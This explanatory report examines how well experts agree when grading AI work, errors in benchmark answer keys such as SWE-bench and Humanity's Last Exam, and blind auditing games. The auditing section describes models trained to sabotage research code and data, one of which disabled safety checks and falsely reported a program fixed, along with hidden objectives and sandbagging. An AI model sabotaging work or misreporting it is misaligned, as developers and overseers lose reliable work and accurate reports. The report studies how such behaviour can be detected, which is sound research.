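| Does it show mathematical insight? | 68.9% |
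| Is the logic faulty? | 66.7% |

These figures leave out cases where a grader answered "not sure" or "not applicable", so they somewhat overstate agreement. Graders could compare the end result with a reference solution, but to find faulty logic they had to follow the argument. Schmitt and colleagues report that mistakes in the models' work are usually hard to spot. A typical flawed proof makes one unjustified simplification, perhaps presented as a "well-known result", and everything after it may be sound. One mathematician can tell a developer fairly dependably whether a model solved a problem, but the developer would need several to find out why it failed.

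Schmitt and colleagues found that some of the disagreements were mistakes by the second grader, who sometimes marked a solution wrong because they didn't know that a result it cited existed. The benchmark's regular graders wrote the problems and should make this mistake less often, so the check probably understates their reliability. Even they sometimes met correct approaches they hadn't known about.

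Graders can do much better on easier mathematics with more supervision, as Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues showed in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025). They had 13 judges mark more than 5,000 AI-written proofs, mostly of problems from school-level competitions. All the judges had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. The procedure had several safeguards:

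- The judges helped to write the instructions, which specified how many gaps and small slips a correct proof could contain. Four of them tried out the procedure on about 300 proofs first.
- They marked each proof simply as correct or incorrect and gave reasons. They had the official solution where one was available.
- They could decline to mark a proof that they found too convoluted or outside their knowledge.
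- After the first few hundred proofs, a language model pointed out possible gaps in each one without giving a verdict.
- A second judge marked about a tenth of the proofs, and a coordinator looked into the disagreements.

The two judges agreed on 90.4% of these proofs. Of the whole collection, 43% of proofs were correct. If the proofs marked twice are similar, kappa is about 0.80, twice the figure for IMProofBench. The studies differ in too many ways to tell how much of the higher agreement came from the instructions. Having only two possible verdicts also helps judges agree, as does letting them skip the proofs they would find hardest.

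Dekoninck and colleagues calculate from the agreement rate that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time, assuming independent mistakes, but this is probably too low. Their coordinator found that most disagreements came from one judge overlooking an error, and both judges will sometimes overlook the same error. The mistakes are also concentrated on flawed proofs. If every disagreement came from a missed flaw, and 57% of the proofs were flawed, each judge would miss about 9% of flawed proofs even with independent mistakes.

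The language model's hints could also have led judges to overlook the same errors. Dekoninck and colleagues found that judges' verdicts agreed with the model's about as often before the hints as after them, so the judges probably weren't just adopting its opinion. This check can't reveal flaws that everyone missed. When the researchers compare people with machine judges, they list the 90.4% as human accuracy, but it measures only how often two judges agreed.

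### Partial credit in tax law

Agreement was far lower in a German study where graders had to decide how many points an incomplete answer deserved. In *SteuerLLM*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested language models on university tax law exams. They split each reference solution into legal statements, each worth a set number of points, and a grader decided how many of those points an answer had earned. Three people with a background in tax law independently graded the same 20 statements. All three gave the same score on only three of them, and the intraclass correlation was 0.367, meaning that only 37% of the variation in scores came from real differences between the answers.

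By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three such graders would have a reliability of 0.63, and reaching 0.80 would take seven. Few developers pay for seven specialists per answer. In this study, most statements in the human check had only one grader.

The figure is low partly because the researchers deliberately picked many statements that an automated grader had given partial credit, since these are the hardest to mark. Leaving out most of the obviously right and wrong answers reduces the variation between answers, which lowers the intraclass correlation even if graders are just as careful. Twenty statements are also too few for a precise estimate. Practising tax lawyers might have agreed more than these three graders did. Two had worked on AI tools at DATEV, a company that serves tax advisers, and the third had a background in economics and researched AI in taxation.

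Wind and colleagues conclude that there is no single authoritative right answer at this level of detail. That is plausible for the number of points, since no legal rule determines whether an answer that reaches the right conclusion without citing the statute deserves half the points or three quarters. But the law often determines whether the conclusion is right. A single score combines both judgments, so low agreement on it doesn't show that specialists disagree about tax law.

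### Near-perfect agreement on narrow criteria

Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, report almost no disagreement. Their benchmark, from Google DeepMind, resembles GDPval in that models have to produce professional reports, spreadsheets and slides. But graders mark each piece of work against a rubric instead of deciding which piece is better. A specialist writes the rubric for each task, with an average of 71 criteria that a grader marks as passed or failed. Each criterion states exactly what to look for, such as a particular value within a given tolerance.

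For 50 of the tasks, three specialists independently checked one AI-produced piece of work against its rubric. Pairs of specialists gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time by GDPval's measure of agreement, and kappa was 0.996. At that rate, two specialists checking the 71 criteria of a typical task would disagree on about one criterion in every seven tasks. Singh and colleagues say they expected such high agreement because the criteria are objective factual checks.

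They tested only criteria rated at least 3 out of 5 for importance, which excluded nearly half of the total, so agreement on minor points of formatting may be lower. They also removed some checks that good work had passed, to balance passes and failures. This probably made the test harder, since graders easily agree on obvious passes.

GDPval and MKA used different tasks and different people, so the contrast alone can't prove that the form of the question caused the difference in agreement. IMProofBench gives better evidence because the same mathematicians judged the same solutions, and their agreement ranged from 67% to 94% depending on what they had to decide. Specialists seem to agree more when they can compare something with a stated answer than when they have to find faults themselves or weigh one quality against another.

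### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric moves much of the judgment from the grader to whoever writes the criteria. Specialists who agree that a report contains the required figure may still disagree about whether it should have been required. MKA's measure of agreement doesn't capture that kind of disagreement, because all three graders received the same criteria, which one specialist had written and another had reviewed.

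Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, asked three people with experience of grading at business schools to judge AI answers to questions about business cases. Each grader wrote a rubric before seeing anyone else's, then scored the answer. On the ten answers that all three graded, they often gave different scores. Yet they rated all of the automatically generated rubrics they were later shown as acceptable or mainly acceptable. Graders will apparently accept a reasonable rubric that differs from their own, so some of the agreement that a shared rubric produces exists only because someone has already decided the points on which graders would differ.

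Someone must also decide how to combine the criteria into a score. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the criteria on average, but met every criterion on only 49.6% of questions. The first figure suggests that the answers need only minor fixes, while the second suggests that about half lack something an instructor expected. Which figure is more informative depends on whether the missing items were essential, but this benchmark weights all of a question's criteria equally. MKA's specialists give each criterion a weight from 1 to 5, which is more realistic but adds another judgment they might disagree on.

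A more serious problem is that a grader who follows a rubric may never look for errors the rubric doesn't mention. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring doesn't check answers for false or unsupported claims outside the rubric. For example, an analysis of whether a company should enter the European market could earn full marks for stating the right market size, naming the main competitors and recommending waiting, even if it cited a regulation that doesn't exist. An experienced consultant reading the whole analysis might reject it for that reason. If a developer trains a model on rubric scores, the scores won't discourage it from inventing regulations.

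Rubrics may also miss qualities that experts notice when they judge the work as a whole. In the original GDPval comparisons, GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Its win rate rose by five percentage points when OpenAI told it to check its work thoroughly, including by looking at images of the finished pages. Singh and colleagues later had a machine judge grade a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, using rubrics released with GDPval. The model scored 88.1% when it could view images and 88.2% when it couldn't. They take this to mean that the important information in GDPval's tasks is in text and spreadsheets. The rubrics may instead give little weight to the appearance of the finished work, which the human experts cared about. The newer model may also be able to lay out a page well without looking at it, so the comparison is only suggestive.

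Rubrics take a long time to write. An MKA specialist spent three to eight hours on each task, collecting the files, solving the task and writing the criteria. That time is easier to justify if many models will take the same test, because checking work against a list is quicker than comparing whole pieces of work. Rubrics work best when specialists can say in advance what a good result must contain. They work less well for an unusual legal strategy or an original proof, because the specialist who wrote the rubric may not have thought of the model's approach.

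### Different standards or missed errors

Some disagreement between specialists may be legitimate because work can be good in different ways. GDPval's graders considered style, structure and appearance as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on layout, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. Two managers could reasonably disagree about whether an attractive presentation with a small error is better than a correct but ugly one.

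If experts disagreed only because their preferences differed, GDPval's win rates would need no correction. Two experts would also agree 71% of the time if, for every pair of work samples, 82% of experts preferred one and 18% the other, with nobody making a mistake. A win rate of 48% would then mean that an expert chosen at random has a 48% chance of preferring the model's work. This is useful to a company that wants to know how clients will react, but it doesn't establish that the model's work is correct 48% of the time or safe to use without checking.

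The objection is much weaker for proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues' coordinator traced most disagreements to overlooked errors, and some of Schmitt and colleagues' second graders didn't know about relevant results. These graders disagreed because one of them had missed something, not because they had different standards for good mathematics. Differences over whether a proof shows insight are easier to defend, since mathematicians can value different things in the same argument.

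For professional work, the published agreement rates don't show whether experts disagree because one of them overlooked something or because they have different priorities. GDPval's experts wrote detailed reasons for their choices, which could help. An expert who preferred a report with a calculation error and never mentioned the error probably missed it. One who mentioned it and still preferred the report was probably weighing it against other qualities. A developer could also show two experts each other's reasons and ask them to judge again. Experts who had overlooked something would often change their minds, while those with different priorities would have less reason to. Some people defer to a confident colleague even when they were right, so the developer would also need to check the disputed facts.

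## Errors found later in answer keys that experts had approved

When two specialists disagree, it is often unclear which is right. Benchmarks sometimes provide a clearer test, because experts approve the questions and answers before release and other people check them again later. Any error found later is one the first experts let through. They didn't know anyone would check their work, so they had no special reason to look harder than usual.

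### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether AI models can fix real software problems. Its creators collected problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects, with the programmers' fixes and the tests that came with them. A model gets the report and the unfixed code, but not the tests. It passes if its fix makes the failing tests succeed and breaks nothing else. The tests serve as the answer key, so a bad test can reject a correct fix.

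OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove bad problems from SWE-bench. The company had 93 developers with Python experience screen 1,699 problems, after a qualifying test based on 50 that its own engineers had labelled carefully. Three developers rated each problem from 0 to 3 on how vague the description was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid fixes. A 2 or 3 from any one developer was enough to exclude a problem. OpenAI excluded 68.3% of the problems and chose 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. It acknowledged that the screening had probably removed some sound problems, but said it was highly confident that the remaining ones could be solved.

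The first outside check was *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), which Florian Brand and Jean-Stanislas Denain wrote for Epoch AI, a research group. They examined 40 of the 85 problems that none of the five best systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. If the other unsolved problems were invalid at the same rate, about 6% of the benchmark was invalid. If that rate also held for problems that only one or two of the systems had solved, the figure was 10%. Their final estimate was 5% to 10%, which they called relatively low.

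OpenAI then checked its own benchmark again and reported a much worse result in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. They found material flaws in 59.4%:

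| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails immediately. In another, the original programmer fixed three faults at once. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

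The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that the engineers reviewed. It comes to 82 problems, so at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems were flawed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though it still quotes the earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

The difference between 14 flawed problems out of 40 and 82 out of 138 is unlikely to be due to chance. Brand and Denain counted doubtful cases as invalid, so they were probably no more lenient than OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI's larger team may have found flaws that Brand and Denain missed.

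OpenAI's figures also give a rough idea of how much the original developers missed. They excluded about 1,160 problems, but 82 flawed ones got through. Even if every excluded problem was really flawed, the panels of three missed at least 6.6% of the flawed problems. If the developers' mistakes were independent, each of them must have missed at least 40%, since 0.4³ is about 6.4%. If they tended to miss the same flaws, each could have missed fewer. Shared misses seem likely with a test like the one for `get_annotation`, because someone who reads it alongside the original fix sees the same name in both and has no reason to be suspicious.

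### What an audit of failures leaves out

OpenAI's audit was designed to find overly strict tests, because those make models fail. Overly lenient tests accept wrong fixes, so they rarely show up among a model's failures. Removing only the overly strict tests can make a benchmark less accurate.

Suppose that 380 of a benchmark's 500 problems have sound tests, 60 have tests that reject every fix, and 60 have tests that accept every fix. A model that writes a correct fix 60% of the time passes 228 of the problems with sound tests and all 60 that accept every fix, so it scores 288 out of 500, or 57.6%. If an auditor checks only the model's failures and removes the 60 problems that reject every fix, the score rises to 288 out of 440, or 65.5%, which is further from the true 60%.

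A random sample avoids this bias. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of 100 random problems from SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI had just recommended as a replacement. The author, who used Claude to analyse the problems, found that lenient tests were common. One task was to let people register with an invitation token and no email address, but neither of its tests checked registration without an email address. Another problem's tests wrongly required "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4" to be false, so a correct program would fail.

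OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro too. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains, an automated filter went through the 731 public tasks, including models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. The company then had these reviewed in two ways:

- AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
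- Five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own view before they saw the filter's analysis. This identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were too lenient, which they reported for 9.4% of the tasks. The agents reported the same problem for 4.1%.

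The engineers never saw the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so they could not catch flaws it had missed. The audit also provides little evidence of how often the engineers would wrongly call a sound task broken. No flagged task had "not broken" as its most common verdict. This may be because the filter was very accurate, or because people who review only suspicious tasks are inclined to find something wrong with them.

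Models evidently pass many broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, but only 482 tasks were sound by the engineers' count and 531 by OpenAI's other count. A model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken tasks by the first count and at least 56 by the second.

A model can pass a flawed test because the test is lenient or because the model remembers the answer. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public code that models may have seen in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't call for. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software, which was correct. Passing a flawed test can therefore be a sign that the model has seen the answer, and this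 was the other reason OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions, mostly in mathematics and science. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium describe how the organisers collected them. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, attracted partly by $500,000 in prizes. The organisers first tried each question on leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this test. People with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then reviewed these, and the organisers or other experts approved the final set.

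*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers spent three to five minutes on each question and did not fully check the answer. This was risky because keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. A model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the key is wrong, so the question is kept.

For example, suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 40 of which have a wrong key, and the model never happens to give the same wrong answer:

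| Model's accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions it fails | Questions with a wrong key | Share of failures with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 384 | 40 | 9% |
| 80% | 192 | 40 | 17% |
| 95% | 48 | 40 | 45% |

If a benchmark keeps only the questions where a model's answer differs from the answer key, and the model is right 80% of the time, an error rate of 4% among the submitted questions becomes 17% among those kept. The finished benchmark can therefore contain many errors even if the contributors were careful.

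Experts who rechecked the published questions for the organisers disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The figure rises to 25% if an answer counts as disputed when only one expert disagrees. These percentages measure disagreement, and some of the experts who disagreed may have been wrong.

In *HLE-Verified*, a larger recheck from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside specialists assess each question, answer and worked solution. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. One answer key had named the wrong part of the brainstem as the site of damage that causes complete paralysis of the nerve controlling most eye movements.

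The share of wrong answers was lower than 73%, because the revised group appears to include questions where only the worked solution was faulty, which doesn't affect a model's score. The test results allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38 percentage points, from 14.4% to 52.5%, on the items whose question or answer the experts had changed. Its score on the whole benchmark rose by 10 points, which is possible only if the changed items make up about 26% of the total. The results for the six other models imply 24% to 29%. Some of the changes corrected only notation, so the share of wrong answers is lower than these estimates.

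Zhai and colleagues treat the higher scores as a sign that the benchmark is now more accurate. The scores are weak evidence of this, because AI models had helped to suggest the new answers. Scores would rise whether the models had been right all along or the experts had leaned towards the models' answers. All seven models now do better on the revised questions than on the benchmark as a whole, which fits either explanation. Zhai and colleagues did take precautions by having two teams of experts propose repairs independently and by again leaving the final decision to humans.

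Errors in a benchmark don't necessarily change which model comes first. Zhai and colleagues cite evidence that they can, including a recheck of MMLU, an older test of knowledge in many subjects. But in their own results, all seven models scored 8 to 12 points higher on the revised version and stayed in the same order. A buyer choosing between these models would have lost little by using the original version, but it would have more seriously misled someone who wanted to know how close AI had come to expert knowledge.

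### Models' failures as pointers to human errors

Wrong keys become easier to find as models improve, through the same arithmetic that filled Humanity's Last Exam with them. A stronger model fails fewer sound questions, so wrong keys make up more of its failures. When models were weak, most failures were model errors. In August 2024 the best system solved only 20% of the original SWE-bench, so an auditor investigating its failures would have spent much of the time on problems that were merely difficult. In the table above, an auditor who checks every failure of the 95% model finds all 40 wrong keys by reading 88 questions instead of 1,000.

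Auditors now deliberately use models' failures to find faulty questions. If several strong models keep failing a question, Zhai and colleagues may send it back to experts to look for an unstated assumption or a wrong key. Low confidence is another clue, since the models' average stated confidence in their answers rose by 2 to 11 points when the experts repaired faulty questions. Models can also do some of the investigating, as agents did when they ran the tests for SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI says that finding such flaws at scale used to be expensive or impractical.

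If models repeatedly fail a question, that is a reason to check it, but not proof that it is flawed. OpenAI's engineers found no material flaw in 56 of the 138 problems that o3 struggled with. A key can also be wrong even when several models agree with it, because they may all make the same mistake as the expert or remember the published answer. Auditors therefore also need to check some questions that models get right.

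### Why trust the second group of experts?

The people who did these audits can be wrong too. If three developers could approve a bad test, six engineers could reject a good one, and a third group might overrule them. Adding reviewers doesn't solve this by itself. If each of six reviewers wrongly flags 10% of sound problems, and they err independently, 47% of sound problems will get at least one flag. OpenAI's second audit is more credible than the first mainly because another team rechecked each flag, whereas in the 2024 audit a single developer's objection was final.

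Errors are also easier to demonstrate than correctness. A reviewer who approves a test has to be confident that it accepts every valid fix, including fixes nobody has written yet, while an auditor can reject it by finding one valid fix that fails. Anyone who doubts the complaint about `get_annotation` can rename the function, run the tests and see them fail. People might still disagree about whether a programmer should have guessed the name, but not about whether the test requires it. Some answers in mathematics are just as easy to check. One formula in Humanity's Last Exam looked plausible but gave wrong results when the auditors worked out small cases.

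Other corrections depend more on interpretation. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and another decides how much of it to accept. One question was what share of the draft should be accepted if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than all of it, because computer chips round numbers differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly all of it, which is correct in theory. But the original answer described what can happen on real hardware, so the problem may have been an ambiguous question rather than a wrong answer.

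The auditors' interests also matter. OpenAI was criticising a benchmark it had helped to create, which makes its findings more believable. But AI developers benefit when errors in a test turn out to explain their models' failures, and both OpenAI and Alibaba sell models that these benchmarks measure. Outsiders can check the coding audits by running the tests, but they would need their own specialists to check many of the science questions. Alibaba's experts did not reach a verdict on 689 of those questions, many of them in fields such as engineering and the humanities. Zhai and colleagues attempted no repairs in those fields because they thought it too hard to establish who was right.

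## Auditors tested on models with planted faults

Researchers who test auditors can avoid disputes about who is right by planting the fault themselves. In a blind auditing game, one team trains several AI models and gives some of them a known bad trait, such as a tendency to damage the developer's work. A second team, which doesn't know which models have the trait, investigates them for a limited time and then has to say which ones do.

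The game produces a hit rate and, if some of the models are harmless, a false alarm rate. Ordinary audits produce neither, because when an auditor approves a model and nothing goes wrong, the model may have been safe or may have a fault that nobody has noticed yet.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, and colleagues described an influential game of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a goal hidden from its users, and four teams tried to identify the goal. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

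The three successes are unlikely to be luck, because the teams had to name a particular goal and had almost no chance of guessing it. The task was also hard for the AI systems of the time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an automated auditor solved the same game in 13% of attempts and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Its success rate rose to 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many parallel runs.

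Three of the four teams succeeded, but all four investigated the same model, so the 75% figure describes how often teams like these would succeed on that model, not their hit rate in general. With a different objective, all four might have succeeded, or none. The game also included no harmless models designed to provoke false alarms, so it doesn't measure how often the same teams would have reported a fault in a sound model.

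### Three saboteurs and two harmless models

Anthropic uses its existing Claude models to write research code, generate training data and monitor other AI agents. A model trying to harm the company could therefore sabotage the next generation of models. Anthropic has cited its audits of new models as evidence that this isn't happening. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an audit would detect such sabotage.

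Researchers prepared five models, all based on a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with inside knowledge of Anthropic's work. Three learned to sabotage that work, for example by deleting data, breaking code or giving unhelpful answers. When one had to fix a crashing program that checks AI outputs for signs of danger, it disabled the checks and reported that the program was fixed. None of the three was trained to evade an audit.

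The audit was a lighter version of the one Anthropic runs before releasing a model:

1. An automated auditor called Petri, itself an AI system, put the models into invented situations and recorded how they behaved. It worked from about 700 different starting instructions and produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit.
2. Petri summarised and scored each transcript, then wrote an overall report on each model and calculated its average scores for various kinds of bad behaviour.
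3. Samuel Bowman, one of the researchers, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, read the reports and some of the transcripts. He had two hours to estimate how likely each model was to be a saboteur.

| Model | Did the automated auditor surface it alone? | Bowman's estimate that it was a saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless: the version all five were based on | | below 50% |
| Harmless: also trained on documents about how Claude should behave | | below 50% |
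| Saboteur: trained on mostly subtle sabotage of coding and questions | no | above 97% |
| Saboteur: trained on mostly subtle sabotage of coding, and on documents describing it | no | above 97% |
| Saboteur: trained on blatant sabotage of coding | yes | above 97% |

Bowman classified all five models correctly. He found examples of open sabotage by each of the saboteurs and wrote that he would try hard to block their broad release. He was less comfortable with the harmless models, one of which had given a clearly false report while monitoring another system. In a real audit he would have followed this up.

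Bowman had two hours for five models, an average of 24 minutes each, so he could read only a small part of the material. He missed some incriminating behaviour that the researchers knew about afterwards, but this didn't affect the result because he needed only a few clear examples to judge a model faulty.

### How the evidence disappeared in the averages

Petri failed to surface two of the saboteurs even though its summaries and scores for individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage correctly. It lost this information when it combined thousands of transcripts into one report and one set of averages.

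A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that transcripts get scores from 1 to 10 for bad behaviour, and that a harmless but erratic model averages 3. A saboteur behaves in the same way except in 20 of its 2,100 transcripts, where it openly wrecks something and scores 10 instead of 3. Its average rises by

20 × (10 − 3) / 2,100 = 0.07

and two harmless models could easily differ by that much by chance. Sorting the transcripts by score would put the 20 worst at or near the top. Bowman did roughly this. He looked through the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour, and found many of the incriminating ones under a heading for bizarre behaviour rather than sabotage.

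The written report had a similar weakness. All five models misbehaved fairly often in scattered, aimless ways, and Petri's overall summaries of the two subtler saboteurs left out the transcripts in which the models sabotaged work or said they intended to. An average is useful for measuring how often a model is rude or careless, but it can hide a single transcript that proves the model does something no sound model would do.

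Treutlein and colleagues say that Petri alone would have succeeded if the harmless models had been as well behaved as Anthropic's commercial Claude models. This is probably true, since all three saboteurs scored much worse than the commercial model. But the two harmless models also scored much worse, so an auditor who used the commercial model as the standard would have had grounds to reject all five. That would have caught every saboteur but raised two false alarms.

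### What three out of three can establish

Catching three saboteurs out of three is a hit rate of 100%, but with so few models the true rate could be far lower. If an auditor catches each saboteur with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of catching three in a row is p³. A 95% confidence interval excludes values of p that would make a result this good less than 2.5% likely. The lowest value that remains is where

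p³ = 0.025

so p is about 0.29. An auditor who misses seven saboteurs in ten would still catch three out of three about once in 40 games. This is the "exact" method for proportions, for which *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives the general formula. For an auditor who has caught every saboteur so far, it works out like this:

| Saboteurs caught | Lowest true hit rate compatible with the result |
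|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 29% |
| 5 of 5 | 48% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% |
| 20 of 20 | 83% |
| 36 of 36 | 90% |
| 72 of 72 | 95% |

The false alarm rate is even less certain. Bowman flagged neither of the two harmless models, but the true rate could still be as high as 84%. By the same method, the success rate of teams like those in the game by Marks and colleagues could be anywhere from 19% to 99%.

Bowman clearly did detect these three models. Somebody who tossed a coin for each model would get all five right once in 32 games, and could not have produced examples of the sabotage. The ranges reflect uncertainty about whether an auditor would detect the next saboteur. They probably understate it, because the calculation treats the three as a random sample of the saboteurs that an auditor might meet, when the same researchers built all three from the same model. One auditor also judged them all, and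 a different auditor might have done worse with the same two hours.

These games are hard to make much larger because each planted fault takes work to create and, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, people can't replay a game once they know the answer. An AI auditor can start afresh as often as researchers like. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models, covering 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, each trained in four ways. They had an AI auditor investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools. That makes 896 attempts per set of tools, compared with three or four in the games with people.

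The AI auditor identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with an ordinary chat window and 58.0% with the best tool. The scoring was generous because the auditor could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. Every model had a planted fault, so the tests could not measure how often the auditor raises false alarms.

Hit rates in the collection depended heavily on how the researchers planted the fault. Models trained on documents describing their behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it. On the easiest group of models, the best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time. A developer who tested its auditors only on models of that kind would get a figure that overstates their ability. Three models are too few to show whether an auditing game has this problem.

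### Easier than a real audit

Bowman knew that he was taking part in a test and what kind of fault to look for. In a real audit, there could be any kind of fault, or none. Petri's usual starting instructions also cover some kinds of fault better than others. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their AI auditor access to Petri's transcripts, it got better at recognising models that deferred too much to users (41 of 64 attempts, up from 17) but worse at recognising a hidden behaviour involving animal welfare (37 of 64, down from 60).

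Three of Bowman's five models were saboteurs, which also affects how much a warning means. Suppose that an auditor has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. If three models in five are saboteurs, 93% of the models that the auditor flags really are saboteurs. If one in a hundred is, the figure is only 8%:

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.083

An auditor whose warnings are nearly always false will struggle to get a release stopped, and may become slower to warn. The game can't show how Bowman would behave after approving a long run of harmless models.

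The saboteurs also made his job easier. They sometimes misbehaved openly, and in coding work that had nothing to do with Anthropic, so there were more chances to catch them. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained them to hide their intentions or to behave well when they noticed a test. But the audit found examples of sabotage even from models that blatantly sabotaged fewer than 1% of ordinary users' coding requests in the researchers' tests.

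The fewer transcripts an audit covers, the more likely it is to miss a rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 transcripts, a set of 2,100 has an 88% chance of containing at least one example. If it misbehaves once in 10,000, the chance falls to 19%, and even a perfect reader would find nothing in the rest of the audits. A model that misbehaves only when it is sure that no one is testing it might leave no examples.

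Auditors have done much worse in harder games. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run at the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors classified one of five models correctly, and two of five when they had more access. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25 auditors reached an AUROC of 0.59 over 104 audits. The 95% interval, 0.37 to 0.77, includes 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

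Bowman's result therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that an experienced auditor with good tools can recognise a model that sabotages openly. That is still worth knowing, because an audit that failed this test would be of little use against anything subtler. The result is much weaker evidence that passing the audit means a model is safe.

### Planted errors in journal articles

Medical journals have tested their peer reviewers in a similar way since the 1990s, with far more people. Editors insert errors into a research paper, send it to reviewers and count the errors each one reports. In a 1998 study by Godlee, Gale and Martyn, no reviewer found more than five of the eight planted errors, according to *The Peer Review Process*. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the study's 221 reviewers found two errors on average and that 16% found none. It also describes a trial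 in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% didn't notice that the paper's results failed to support its conclusions.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, the largest of these trials, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent three papers with nine major errors each to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, which are hit rates of 29%, 30% and 33%. With this many reviewers, these rates are precise to within a few percentage points. Journal reviewers' hit rates in practice are therefore about the same as the lowest rate consistent with Bowman's result.

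The share of errors a reviewer finds can't be compared directly with the share of sabotaging models an auditor catches, though, because a model may misbehave in many transcripts and the auditor has to recognise only one. If an auditor has a 30% chance of noticing each incriminating transcript they read, independently of the others, they will catch a model 97% of the time when they read ten such transcripts, but only 30% of the time when they read one. An auditor can therefore catch most models that misbehave often while missing most of the incriminating transcripts they read.

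Independence is doubtful here as well. If every reviewer in the 1998 study had had the same 25% chance of spotting each error, about 10% of them would have found none. In fact 16% found none, which suggests that some reviewers were considerably less skilled or careful than others. An auditing game with one auditor can't reveal such differences.

An examiner's most important task, with a paper or a model, is to find any fault serious enough to block its publication or release. In the *BMJ* trial, the error reviewers detected most often was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject. Many of the reviewers who didn't reject a paper had therefore missed a basic flaw, rather than noticing it and deciding it was tolerable.

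Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned some reviewers to face-to-face training or a self-taught course, and neither had more than a slight effect on the number of errors they found. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of training for reviewers and concluded that it may slightly improve their ability to detect errors.

All these rates depend on how well the researchers hid the errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, but the systems found the first set too easily for the test to be useful. He then made the errors harder, partly by deleting important information instead of inserting mistakes. The best of 11 systems caught 71 of the 100 new errors, and the worst caught 30.

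Seven errors escaped every system. All seven were deletions, such as a missing statement that the paper had reported all its measures, and missing text is harder to notice than wrong text. Treutlein and colleagues expect a similar difficulty with a model that does its work slightly worse than it could, because each poor result would look like an honest mistake. To catch such a model, auditors might have to compare its average performance over many tasks, which the researchers had not seen automated auditors do well.

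## What red-teamers find, miss and disagree about

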